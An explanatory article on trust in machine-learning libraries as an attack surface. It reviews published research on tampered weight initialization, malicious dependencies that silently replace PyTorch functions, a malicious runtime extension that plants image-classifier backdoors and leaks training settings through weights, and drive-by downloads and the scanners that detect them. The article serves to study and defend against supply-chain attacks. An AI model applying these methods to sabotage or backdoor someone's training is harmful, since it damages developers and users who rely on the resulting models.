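# Trust in Machine-Learning Libraries as an Attack Surface, and the Drive-By Download of Malicious Code

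## What a training run takes from its libraries

A library is reusable code that a program loads so that its developer does not have to rewrite common functions. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, often called frameworks, contain the code for building and training neural networks. Nearly everyone who trains a network uses one of them, and very few have read its code.

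That makes the library an attack surface, a place where an attacker can get into a system. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software or files they get from someone else. A drive-by download is malicious code that reaches a computer when its user visits a web page, without the user knowingly agreeing to install anything. A German research group, Grosse, Trost and colleagues, brought both ideas together. Their 2019 manuscript, *Adversarial Initialization*, showed that a tampered library could cripple a neural network just by reordering the random numbers the network starts from. A later version, *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019), added an argument about how the tampered library might get onto a developer's machine. This version became the conference paper *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

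The more of a training run the developer leaves to other people's code, the more such an attacker could do.

### From the registry to the import

Suppose a developer wants to sort small pictures of clothing into ten kinds, using Fashion-MNIST, a public set of 70,000 black-and-white 28 × 28 pixel images. The script may be forty lines of Python. Before it can run, the developer has to install the PyTorch library, using one command that tells pip, Python's standard installer, to fetch it from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. PyPI's staff and outside researchers look for malicious packages and remove those they find, but a notice on PyTorch's page there describes PyPI as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

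PyTorch released *torch 2.15.0* on 28 October 2026. The release consists of 28 files, all of them wheels (packages that are ready to install), with one for each combination of platform and Python build. The file for an ordinary Linux machine is about 539 MB. Much of the content is compiled machine code, which a developer cannot simply open and read. Developers can compile PyTorch from its public source code instead, and PyTorch estimates that the first build takes 30 to 60 minutes and at least 10 GB of disk space. The release has no provenance data, the verifiable record of a file's origin that publishers can attach on PyPI.

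PyTorch needs other libraries to run, called dependencies, and lists 14 direct ones. Six are NVIDIA components for computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and most of the rest are general tools for symbolic algebra, graphs, filling in text templates, and locking files. The list fixes an exact version for most of the NVIDIA components. It gives no version for the file-locking and template libraries, so on a fresh machine pip normally installs the newest compatible version of each. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, which pip also fetches. A developer who installs PyTorch therefore accepts code from a dozen or more separate projects.

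If every library came as a wheel, only pip's code has run up to this point. The Python Packaging User Guide describes a wheel's files as needing only to be in the right place on the target machine. If pip finds no wheel for a library, it falls back on the source distribution, an archive of raw source code, and builds a wheel from it, according to the guide's *Package Formats*. In the traditional set-up that pip's documentation describes, this means running the package's own script, setup.py, so a stranger's code runs during installation, before the developer has imported anything. *PEP 427*, the proposal that introduced the wheel format, says that source distributions run arbitrary code to build and install.

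A wheel can also bring in early-running code by including a start-up hook, which makes Python run code every time it starts. According to Python's *site* documentation, this happens whether or not a program uses the module concerned. The older kind of hook is a line of code in a .pth file. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, introduces a stricter kind, a .start file, which can only name functions for Python to call. From version 3.18, Python will ignore the old executable lines. Warsaw (2026) proposed the change in *PEP 829* and mentioned that recent supply-chain attacks had used .pth files. The new files are easier to audit, but Warsaw concedes that a malicious package can still run code through them. When Python's Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, it agreed that the change narrows one route but leaves the broader threat largely unchanged.

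Then the script starts, and its first line imports PyTorch. According to the release notes for version 3.15 (Python, 2026), Python imports a module by locating its file, reading it from disk, compiling it to bytecode (an intermediate form that the interpreter can run) and executing all its top-level code, meaning the code outside any function. Version 3.15 also lets developers mark an import as lazy, which delays these steps until the program first uses the imported name but does not restrict what the code may do once it runs.

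Imported code normally runs in the same process as the script and with the developer's permissions, so it can read the developer's files, open network connections, and replace functions in other libraries. A malicious dependency could therefore change how PyTorch behaves without modifying any of PyTorch's files.

Even a careful developer would struggle to read all of this code before running it. By PyTorch's own count, PyTorch 2.9 contained 3,216 commits (individual sets of changes) from 452 contributors since the previous version, and for 2026 PyTorch moved from a release every quarter to one every two months. Someone who had read the whole library once would have to start on the next release's changes almost immediately.

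### Layers and the numbers they start from

The script now describes the network. Grosse and colleagues used one that suits the example: 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then 392 neurons, then 49, then one output for each of the ten kinds of clothing. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight for that input, and adds up the products. It then adds one more number, its bias. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, here all on the same inputs. The sum then goes through an activation function, usually ReLU, which is max(0, z): positive sums pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. For a whole layer this makes

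output = ReLU(W · input + b)

where W is a matrix with one row of weights for each neuron and b is the list of biases. The last layer has a function called softmax in place of ReLU, and softmax turns the ten sums into ten probabilities. The network has 327,026 weights and 451 biases. The developer writes three or four lines to create it, and the code behind those lines is torch.nn, PyTorch's component for layers.

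The same lines fill W with initial weights, the random values that the network's parameters hold before training starts. These come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same numbers, so developers set one when they want to repeat a run. Still, Grosse and colleagues saw accuracy differ by up to 2% between seemingly identical runs because of parallel computing on GPUs. In a typical script, the developer chooses only the seed, while library code supplies the generator and decides where each number goes in the matrix.

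The weights start as random numbers so that the neurons in a layer can learn different things. If every weight in the layer had the same value, all 392 neurons would compute the same sum. If the next layer also gave their outputs equal weight, each neuron would receive the same correction in training, and they would all stay identical. The layer could then compute no more than a single neuron could.

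The initial weights also have to be the right size. For a neuron with n inputs and independent weights with mean zero, the variance of the weighted sum is n · Var(w) · E[x²], where Var(w) is the variance of the weights and E[x²] is the average squared input. The inputs come from the previous layer, where ReLU has set about half of the sums to zero, so E[x²] is about half the variance of those sums. The variance therefore changes by a factor of n · Var(w) / 2 from one layer to the next. If that factor is 2, the variance grows about a millionfold over twenty layers, and if it is ½, the variance shrinks by as much. The training signal that later passes back through the same matrices explodes or vanishes in a similar way, and training crashes or stalls.

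He initialization, named after Kaiming He, sets the factor to 1. It draws weights with mean zero and variance 2/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron. For the first layer of the example, the variance is 2/784, or about 0.0026, and the standard deviation is about 0.05. The older Glorot initialization, also called Xavier after Xavier Glorot, uses a variance of 2/(fan-in + fan-out), where fan-out is the number of neurons in the layer. It is a compromise between keeping the signal steady in the forward pass and in the backward pass, and it does not account for ReLU. For the same layer, the variance is 2/1176, or about 0.0017.

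Both recipes set the mean and variance of the weights but leave their order to chance. Grosse and colleagues point out that people typically do not consider the order of the weights at all. Their attack exploits this by rearranging the numbers the PRNG drew without changing any of them.

### The first weight update

Training processes the images in batches of, say, 64. PyTorch's DataLoader assembles the batches and can shuffle the images first, again using a PRNG. One full pass through the training images is an epoch. The first batch goes through the three layers, and a loss function, also from the library, measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the correct labels.

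PyTorch's autograd component next computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Autograd records every operation of the forward pass, then goes through the record in reverse, applying the chain rule of calculus at each step, a process called backpropagation. The slope of ReLU is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one, so if a neuron's sum is negative for every image in the batch, the gradient for all its incoming weights is zero. A neuron that outputs zero on nearly all inputs is called inactive, and it learns almost nothing.

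The last piece is the optimizer, which changes the weights. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. Adam, a popular alternative, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, with a correction for the first few steps. On the first step, both averages come from a single gradient, so the quotient is close to +1 or −1, and nearly every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate, which is 0.001 by default. According to PyTorch (2026), Adam, Adagrad and stochastic gradient descent can each now run as a single kernel, which is one compiled program on the GPU. A developer cannot follow the arithmetic inside that kernel line by line in Python.

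By the end of the network's first update, the developer has supplied the layer sizes, the images, the learning rate and maybe a random seed, and library code has done practically all of the computing.

### The attacker in the 2019 version

Grosse and colleagues assume this division of labour in their attack. Their victim is training a classifier for a new task and has no good estimate of the accuracy to expect or the number of epochs needed. The victim monitors the loss and the mean and variance of the weights, and will become suspicious if gradients explode or drop to zero, or if training fails outright. If the network trains normally but ends up mediocre, the victim is likely to blame too little data or too small a network rather than suspect an attack.

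The attacker aims for slower training, lower accuracy or both, while keeping accuracy above random guessing so that nobody looks for a cause. The manuscript gives the example of a company that decides to try deep learning while an attacker swaps its library. The company may then spend longer on development, ship a worse product or abandon the project as too expensive.

The threat model lets the attacker alter the library in any way, but not change how the victim uses it. The manuscript gives two examples of how this could happen. The attacker could exploit a security breach to replace the library on the victim's computer, or publish a tampered precompiled version online. The researchers found the second plausible because deep-learning packages change so quickly that people resort to unofficial builds.

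The threat model assumes that the attacker knows neither the task nor the data, which sets the attack apart from data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training examples. The attacker can use only what passes through the library's interface, such as the layer sizes and the learning rate. In the attack they carried out, the researchers used only the shapes of the weight matrices, in the order in which the library initializes them. They also required the tampering to preserve the shape, mean and variance of the weights.

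This last condition rules out cruder sabotage. Scaling the weights up or down would spoil training, but basic statistics would reveal it. If the library secretly created smaller matrices, the victim would notice as soon as they inspected or saved the model. The victim would probably also notice a falsified learning rate when tuning it. The same is true of dropout, an optional technique that randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training, and an attack on dropout would not affect a victim who trains without it.

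The attacker's goal in this threat model is a little odd given the access it assumes. Someone who can rewrite a library at will can run any code on the victim's machine, and could copy the training data or the company's passwords. Reordering weights makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants to sabotage quietly, such as a competitor, and the manuscript does mention a market player harming a rival's product.

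### The argument for delivery by drive-by download

The later version takes up the question of access directly, in a section with the title "Why would I care?". The argument of Grosse and colleagues is two sentences long and has three steps:

1. Trust in libraries is a recognised threat, in machine learning as well as elsewhere.
2. To get the malicious code onto a developer's machine, an attacker needs nothing more elaborate than a drive-by download.
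3. This holds if no corresponding defence is in place.

The researchers support each step with citations. For the first, they cite five papers, three on libraries in mobile apps and websites and two on attacks against deep-learning systems. For the second, they cite one 2013 paper analyzing drive-by downloads, and for the third, three papers on detecting malicious web pages or predicting attacks from them. None of their own experiments tests delivery, because the experiments begin with the initialization already under the attacker's control.

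Any one of these steps could fail even if the others hold. Researchers may well agree that libraries are a threat but have in mind dangers quite different from a sabotaged training run. After infecting a machine, the malicious code must still find the installed library and change how it draws weights. If browsers now stop nearly all drive-by downloads by default, the proviso about defences could exclude most cases. The following sections test each step against the published evidence.

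## Research that treats trust in libraries as a threat

Grosse and colleagues support the first step of their argument with five papers that describe rather different dangers.

The most familiar danger is a library with bugs. Its developers meant no harm, but an attacker who controls only its input can use a malformed image or sound file to crash the program or take it over. A library can also have more privileges than its job requires. For example, an advertising library in a phone app may be able to read the user's location because the app can. In that case, the potential attackers are the library's own makers and anyone who can send it new instructions.

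Finally, someone who controls a library's code can alter it on purpose. The attack by Grosse and colleagues depends on this. Their attacker has changed how the library arranges the initial weights, and the victim's inputs to the library are all normal.

These dangers can combine. A bug may let an attacker onto a machine, where they could alter its libraries, and an altered library does more harm if it has wide access. But a survey showing that many libraries are old and buggy is not evidence that anyone tampers with them.

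### Libraries in phone apps and web pages

Free Android apps often contain a library that fetches and displays ads. Michael Grace, Wu Zhou and colleagues examined these libraries in *Unsafe Exposure Analysis of Mobile In-App Advertisements*, a conference paper that North Carolina State University (2012) announced in a press release. According to NDTV, the researchers sampled 100,000 Google Play apps in the spring of 2011 and studied 100 typical ad libraries from them. In 297 apps, or one in 337, the ad library downloaded code from the internet and ran it. Xuxian Jiang, a co-author, warned that such code "could be anything", and gave the example of an exploit that takes control of the phone, as in the then recently discovered Android malware RootSmart.

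*AdSplit* (2012), an article on separating ads from apps, mentions that the team also found ad libraries that sent sensitive information to advertisers' servers. It also reports that 47% of the apps that asked for permission to list the tasks running on the phone did so only for their ad libraries. *Free for All! Assessing User Data Exposure to Advertising Libraries on Android* explains that an ad library does not have to ask for permissions itself, because it inherits those of the app that contains it.

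Grace and colleagues' paper is therefore mainly about privileges. The 297 apps come closest to the attack on initial weights, since whoever controls the server can change what the library does long after the app's developer has chosen and tested it. Grace and colleagues found that this mechanism was unsafe, but they did not count libraries that an outsider had taken over. Their findings describe Android in 2011.

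The other two papers on apps and websites are about keeping track of libraries. *Reliable Third-Party Library Detection in Android and its Security Applications* (Backes, Bugiel and Derr, 2016) is about recognising which outside libraries an Android app contains. This is hard to tell from the finished app alone, and without this information, people cannot tell whether the app includes a library with a known flaw. *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me* (Lauinger and colleagues, 2017) analyses the use of outdated JavaScript libraries on websites. Outdated libraries are a risk mostly because attackers can look up the bugs that newer versions fix.

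Both papers support the broad idea that developers depend on other people's code without watching it closely. They only weakly support anything more specific, because an outdated library can be exactly what its authors released.

### Bugs in deep-learning frameworks

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the more relevant of the two citations for machine learning. It covers TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7, an ancestor of PyTorch. TensorFlow had more than 887,000 lines of code, Torch more than 590,000 and Caffe more than 127,000. Caffe was the smallest but had the most dependencies, 137, against 97 for TensorFlow and 48 for Torch. The dependency counts are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted compiled libraries for Caffe and imported Python or Lua modules for the other two.

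The researchers searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random or slightly corrupted inputs and watching for failures. They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. All 15 are in dependencies rather than in the frameworks' own code, and 11 are in OpenCV, a library that reads and processes images.

The consequences varied. A bug in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, could send a program into an endless loop, and a sample sound classifier built on TensorFlow hung when the researchers gave it a crafted sound file. A bug in OpenCV allowed a malformed image to write outside its allotted memory, possibly overwriting the classification result. Another, in the code that reads bitmap images, let the researchers use a crafted image to open a remote shell (a command line that an attacker can use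 from another computer) through one of Caffe's sample programs.

In all of these attacks, the attacker sends the library a bad file and never changes the library itself. Xiao and colleagues do establish that machine-learning developers rely on layers of code that are often invisible to them. This reliance is the trust that Grosse and colleagues have in mind. The remote shell is also indirectly relevant, because the 2019 manuscript lists a security breach as one way to replace a library, and a malformed training image could in principle cause such a breach.

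Xiao and colleagues also point out how hard it is to tell insufficient training from deliberate manipulation. They were thinking of an attacker who wants particular inputs misclassified, but a victim of the attack on initial weights, whose whole network is mediocre, has the same difficulty.

*Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017), which Grosse and colleagues do not cite, comes closer to their attacker's goals. It considers an attacker who wants only to make a machine-learning program give wrong results without anyone noticing, and has no interest in taking over the computer. Ordinary fuzzers miss this kind of failure because they look for crashes, so the researchers changed the program under test. They started with a photo in which OpenCV found a face, suppressed the crashes that came from reading broken images, and made the program crash whenever it found no face. The fuzzer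 could then detect wrong answers as crashes. After 10.1 million variations, it produced a valid image that Google Photos displayed as a face. OpenCV rendered the same image incorrectly and found no face in it.

The team found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a tool that groups malware samples by behaviour), one in scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to open compressed files. They could not exploit one of the Malheur bugs, but the other let a single malicious file corrupt Malheur's data about other people's samples and so spoil the grouping. They demonstrated this with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attack would have been harder.

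The maintainers' reactions are perhaps the most useful part of the paper. Three bugs that let an attacker crash a program or run code received CVE numbers. The bugs that only made results wrong received none, and maintainers labelled many of them WONTFIX, meaning they did not intend to fix them. It was also unclear who should fix a flaw in a dependency. Stevens and colleagues ask whether Malheur's maintainers should have to worry about bugs in libarchive. If maintainers do not regard a wrong model as a security problem, a library that quietly trains worse networks could easily escape their scrutiny too.

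Stevens and colleagues report that OpenCV's maintainers acknowledged three vulnerabilities, but Xiao and colleagues, who cite the earlier paper, write that the developers had not confirmed any vulnerabilities from it.

Such bugs are common. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 3,049 vulnerabilities from the CVE catalogue and from tools including TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Caffe and OpenCV. They concluded that vulnerabilities in deep-learning systems are harder to detect and fix than those in traditional software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that code repositories for large language models often depend on packages with known vulnerabilities.

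### The paper on fault injection

The other machine-learning citation, *Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017), concerns hardware rather than libraries. Fault injection means disturbing a computer's hardware so that it stores or computes something wrong, for example by flipping bits in the memory that holds a network's weights. Liu and colleagues presented the paper at a conference on computer-aided chip design. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also treats fault injection as a hardware attack, one that depends on physical access and on reaching the right part of the memory.

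A fault-injection attack works just as well when every library on the machine is genuine. It resembles the attack of Grosse and colleagues in that both damage a network through its weights, but they cite it to support a different claim. Their reference list contains three papers with different first authors named Liu, so the citation may be a mistake. Without it, their only evidence from machine learning is one paper about bugs.

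### Harmless-looking code in a dependency

Later researchers have studied the danger that the 2019 citations leave out. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) consider an attacker who contributes code to an open-source package that a machine-learning service depends on. The service's operators know about supply-chain attacks and watch for suspicious system calls and unexpected network traffic, so the attacker's code avoids both and only changes variables inside the running program.

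A dependency runs in the same process as PyTorch, so it can replace PyTorch's functions, and importing PyTorch again does not undo the change. When the program calls one of the dependency's functions, that function can also access the caller's local variables, even those it was not passed.

In one example, a service shrinks images before classifying them. Area interpolation averages all the pixels in a region, while nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one pixel and drops the others, so an attacker can prepare a large picture that turns into a different picture when the service shrinks it with the second method. Gao and colleagues show that a dependency can redefine the "area" option in TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, so that it selects nearest-neighbour interpolation. The service's own code still specifies the safe method, and anyone reading that code would find nothing wrong.

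In another example, an altered dependency disables a defence against model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. The defence rejects queries if several fall unusually close to the boundary between two classes, and it judges closeness by the gap between the two highest probabilities. The dependency replaces softmax with a version that widens this gap. The predicted labels stay the same, so the service appears to work normally.

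A dependency can also replace the function that computes a model's outputs and add a backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone with secret knowledge can trigger. In the paper's example, the trigger is a handful of pixels with particular values. If the model generates images, the same access lets the attacker extract its weights by hiding them in the images. A 256 × 256 colour image has 3 × 256 × 256 colour values, so hiding one bit in each stores 24 KB.

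The examples are all short pieces of code, and the paper does not measure how often the attacks would succeed against a real service. It also assumes that the package's maintainers accept the attacker's contribution, which may well be the hardest part. Gao and colleagues write that packages rarely modify each other, so a reviewer could look for malicious code by checking for packages that do. They are more pessimistic about checking a program while it runs, because the malicious dependency could overwrite the check too.

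The paper fills in a step missing from the attack on initial weights by describing how a dependency can replace a library function. An attacker who can replace softmax this way can also replace the function that draws the initial weights, or target the random number generator, which is also on the researchers' list of targets.

It also gives the attacker more packages to choose from. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. Requests, a widely used library for fetching data from the web, had 14. No package from the popular Linux projects they used for comparison had more than 150.

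### How open-source projects discuss the risk

The same researchers wanted to know whether machine-learning projects take more care because of this. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub. GPT-3.5 picked out posts that might mention a safeguard against supply-chain attacks, and GPT-4 then identified the safeguard. Two security researchers checked a random sample of 200 pull requests by hand. In that sample, the models had found 97.8% of the relevant pull requests, and 78.9% of those they flagged were relevant.

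The basic frameworks came out near the bottom:

| Project | Issues and pull requests | Flagged as about supply-chain safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning | 17,225 | 4.31% |
| Transformers | 28,867 | 3.06% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1.83% |
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1.40% |
| Keras | 18,293 | 0.87% |

If the error rates from the sample hold throughout, the true shares are about a fifth lower. The most widespread topic was version pinning, which means fixing the exact version of a dependency. It came up at least ten times in 21 of the 50 projects. Gao and colleagues read the posts and found that developers mostly wanted to keep their programs working rather than to stop attacks. Only six projects discussed isolating code at least ten times, and only two discussed a process for vetting dependencies that often.

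The researchers ran the same analysis on 302,033 posts from 50 popular Linux projects and found a very similar spread. Machine-learning developers seem about as aware of the problem as other developers, but Gao and colleagues think they need to be more careful because a tampered dependency can do so much to a model.

The percentages are a fairly crude measure of awareness. A project that receives thousands of routine bug reports will have a low percentage even if its maintainers are careful, and developers often report serious vulnerabilities privately. Other research that *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites found that developers of AI projects repeatedly raise supply-chain concerns when they report security issues. The two findings are compatible, because a topic can be common among security reports and still rare among all posts.

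PyTorch merged 737 of the 1,148 closed pull requests in this category, or 64%, compared with 80% for TensorFlow and 84% for Transformers. Gao and colleagues looked at some recent rejections and found two proposals from 2024 to stop requiring fsspec, a file-access library, and networkx, a graph library. The contributor had mentioned the risk of supply-chain attacks. A maintainer replied that fsspec was not a large package and that many people now needed it anyway, and added: "I'm not sure the value of landing this PR." The reply does not address the contributor's point that each extra package gives an attacker another way in, though it is reasonable if the drawback of a dependency is its size.

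### A malicious extension to the runtime

Rahaman and colleagues target the runtime, the software below Python that carries out a network's operations on a particular chip. Because there are so many kinds of chips, runtimes accept extensions from other developers. For speed, these extensions work directly on the numbers in memory, including the weights and gradients. The researchers built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, called AiSpy, and assume that a victim installs it from PyPI, believing it will speed up training. It needs only the user's ordinary permissions, and it opens no network connections because these might reveal it.

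In the main experiment the extension has an accomplice, who slips a poisoned image into the training data. The image carries a trigger for a backdoor and, on top of it, a faint pattern *c* that looks like noise. The extension knows the pattern and computes a score for every training image *x*:

score = ⟨x, c⟩ / ‖c‖²

Here ⟨x, c⟩ is the sum of the products of matching pixel values, and ‖c‖² is the same sum for the pattern with itself. The score is close to zero for a normal image and close to α if the accomplice has added the pattern with strength α. The pattern remains detectable after ordinary cropping or colour changes because the score draws on all the pixels. When the extension detects the pattern, it removes it, inserts the image into the next 200 batches and multiplies the gradient by five, so the network learns from one image as if it had seen a great many.

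The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with a single poisoned image and measured how often the trigger then produced the attacker's chosen label. They tried two triggers, a visible white square and a barely perceptible warping of the image:

| Training data | Without the extension (square / warp) | With the extension (square / warp) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% / 3.2% | 97.2% / 97.7% |
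| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 94.7% / 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% / 1.2% | 92.9% / 92.0% |

The paper's introduction claims over 97% on all three datasets, but only CIFAR-10 reaches that figure. The paper also puts the share of poisoned data at 0.02% and says that a thousandfold amplification raises it to an effective 20%. However, one image among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 0.002%, which the same amplification would raise to 2%. The measured effect is large either way, but the explanation of why these settings suffice is not quite right.

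In a further experiment, the extension stole the victim's training recipe (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). It encoded the recipe in 14 bits and spread each bit over 1,024 of the finished model's weights. After the model's release, an accomplice recovered every bit in all 57 runs, and the language models performed practically as well as before. But the paper probably overstates how useful the recipe is, because it compares the best settings with ones drawn at random from a plausible range. A competent competitor would choose better settings than these without stealing anything, since in some cases the random settings left a model much worse than it had been before the extra training.

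Rahaman and colleagues also describe a version that sabotages training by disturbing selected weights, with a goal similar to that of Grosse and colleagues. This version needs no accomplice and, unlike the attack on initial weights, can monitor training and adapt to it, but it must stay active throughout.

Five malware scanners raised no alarm about the extension. According to the researchers, no public set of scanning rules covers malicious runtime extensions, so the test exposed a gap in the rules but did not show that the extension could fool a scanner designed to find it. A simple detector based on timing and activation statistics did no better than chance. Package signing would not help much either, because it confirms where a package came from, not what it does to the weights.

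How much an extension can access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime exposes the most during training. In TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks, a plug-in receives only the inputs it has declared. PyTorch gives extensions no general access to a network's numbers, though code in the same process can reach them through documented hooks. For someone training a clothing classifier in PyTorch, the ordinary Python dependency that Gao and colleagues describe is probably a more pressing worry than an extension.

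### Models that other people download

People can also build on networks that others have trained. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosts more than two million, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these open models carry significant supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. For example, an attacker might replace a model with malware, or its developers might have trained it with a vulnerable version of a framework or on poisoned data.

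The slides for the talk *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* adapt a standard diagram of the software supply chain, replacing the build step, which turns source code into a package, with training. The diagram marks eight points of attack, from an unauthorised change to the source code to a user obtaining a compromised package. A tampered PyTorch would count as a compromised dependency. It would damage the model during training, and if the victim then published the model, the damage would reach people who never installed the library. This spread matters more for backdoors than for the attack on initial weights, which produces a mediocre network that would probably not find many users.

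Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, which open-source developers already use to sign software. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) summarises a September 2024 industry meeting at which one participant still called verifying a downloaded model's authorship and integrity an open problem. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcing signature checks on downloaded models as a manual job. Even routine checks would not expose a tampered library, because a developer who unknowingly trained with one would sign the damaged model in good faith.

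## How a drive-by download works and what blocks it at each stage

Grosse and colleagues base their claim about a "simple drive-by download" on *Anatomy of Drive-by Download Attack* (Le, Welch and colleagues, 2013), which is mainly about detection. Le and colleagues used what happens in a browser when it loads an attack page to develop a common framework for comparing methods that classify web pages as malicious or harmless. They described drive-by downloads as a common attack of recent years, but that description is now more than a decade old.

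*Large-scale drive-by download detection* (Dens and Bogaard, 2015) summarises the drive-by download framework as four stages, from placing malicious content on a web page to carrying out the malicious activity. The visitor's browser often passes through several servers along the way, and at some point the attacker has to exploit a flaw in the browser or persuade the visitor to run something.

Some writers use "drive-by download" only for the silent kind, where loading the page is enough to install malware. Others also include pages that trick people into installing it. For example, MITRE's *Drive-by Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists a group called Mustard Tempest, which often disguises its drive-by downloads as browser updates. The visitor does not knowingly agree to install malware in either case, but browsers have become much better at stopping the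 silent kind.

### Placing the code on a page

An attacker can set up a malicious website and lure people to it. According to the security site Securelist, this was typical in the early days, and attackers later began to break into legitimate websites and add their code there. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Mitigating Drive-by Downloads* (2021) describes the attack only as a visit to a legitimate but compromised site. The security problem may also lie with a third party. Dens and Bogaard cite several cases in which attackers had compromised an advertising network, which then delivered malicious code to ordinary websites along with the ads. Visiting only reputable sites is therefore a fairly weak precaution.

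Attackers who want particular victims can choose a site those people visit, which is called a watering-hole attack. MITRE's examples include a group that used media and magazine websites. An attacker targeting machine-learning developers might pick a forum or a collection of tutorials. The hypothetical competitor in the 2019 manuscript would have a harder time, because it would need a site that one company's developers visit and that it can break into.

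Drive-by downloads were once very common. Securelist reproduces a chart from a Google study showing that the share of searches that returned an infected site rose over the study period. *Revolver* (Kapravelos, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2013) cites a Microsoft count of more than 3.5 million computers targeted by web-based exploits in the first quarter of 2012. The abstract of Puttaroo's doctoral thesis, *A behavioural study in runtime analysis environments and drive-by download attacks* (2017), attributes 77% of known attacks on client systems to drive-by downloads, but the Kaspersky figure behind this, 77.26%, is for attacks from malicious websites, which is a broader category.

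The main defence at this stage is a blocklist such as Google Safe Browsing. The browser checks each address against the list before opening it, and shows a warning or drops the connection if it finds a match. A blocklist can only stop malicious pages that someone has already found.

### Scanning the web for malicious pages

The most direct way to test a page is to open it with a honeyclient, a browser in an isolated virtual machine, and check whether the visit created files or started programs that no ordinary page would. This can take tens of seconds per page, which is far too slow for checking the whole web. Other tools run the page's scripts in an emulated browser, but they are not much faster.

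Grosse and colleagues cite three research systems as examples of defences. The oldest, *Prophiler* (Canali, Cova and colleagues, 2011), addresses this bottleneck with a filter that reads a page without running any of its code. The filter computes 77 features. Nineteen come from the page's HTML (the markup that defines its structure), such as the number of elements too small for a visitor to see. Another 25 come from its JavaScript, such as very long strings that could conceal machine code, and 33 come from its address and host, such as how recently someone registered the domain.

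The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of these groups, using 787 pages that launched drive-by downloads and 51,171 pages from the 100 most popular websites. Each classifier alone missed about 10% to 21% of the malicious pages. Therefore, if any of the three flags a page as suspicious, Prophiler sends it to Wepawet, the team's slower tool that runs the scripts.

| Test | Pages | Harmless pages flagged | Malicious pages missed |
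|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that users sent to Wepawet over 15 days | 153,115 | 10.4% | 0.54% |
| 60-day crawl of the web | 18,939,908 | 13.7% | about 0.25% |
| Comparison with earlier methods | 15,000 | 9.88% | 0.77% |

The 0.25% miss rate is an estimate from a sample. Canali and colleagues took a random 1% of the pages that Prophiler passed as harmless during the crawl, 162,315 in all, and Wepawet found three malicious pages among them. That suggests Prophiler missed about 300 malicious pages in the whole crawl, compared with roughly 118,000 that it caught. In the comparison test, a classifier that used all the features from four earlier papers missed 2.84% of the malicious pages and flagged 17.09% of the harmless ones.

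Flagging one harmless page in ten is acceptable for a filter, because Wepawet checks those pages again and the errors only use extra computing time. That error rate would make Prophiler unusable in a browser. It could therefore protect developers only indirectly, by helping someone compile a better blocklist, and not by running on their laptops.

Wepawet confirmed an average of 1,968 malicious pages a day, or about 0.6% of those crawled. The share for the web as a whole was probably much lower, because the crawler followed links from spam emails and searched for trending topics, which attackers often exploited. It also posed as Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP to provoke attacks.

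The first two tests used Wepawet's classifications to label pages as malicious or benign, so attacks that evaded Wepawet did not appear in the error rates.

### Redirecting the visitor and hiding from scanners

The compromised page often sends visitors to another server that carries out the attack. *Detecting Malicious Landing Pages in Malware Distribution Networks*, by Wang, Stokes and colleagues, describes networks in which a landing page attracts visitors, intermediate servers redirect them, and an exploit server attempts the break-in. This lets an attacker replace an exploit server without breaking into all the landing pages again.

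It also lets the attacker choose whom to attack. Some malicious pages attack only visitors who seem to have come from a search engine, so Canali and colleagues configured their crawler to look like such a visitor. A malicious site may also recognise the network addresses of security researchers and show them a harmless page. A blocklist can break the chain at any server on the list, but it will not include a server that has sent scanners only harmless content.

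Revolver, another of the three systems, looks for a related trick, in which a script does nothing harmful if it detects that it is running in an analysis tool. Kapravelos and colleagues write that scanners could recognise the first exploits by fixed patterns in their text, so attackers scrambled the text. Researchers then began running the scripts, and attackers responded with scripts that could detect analysis.

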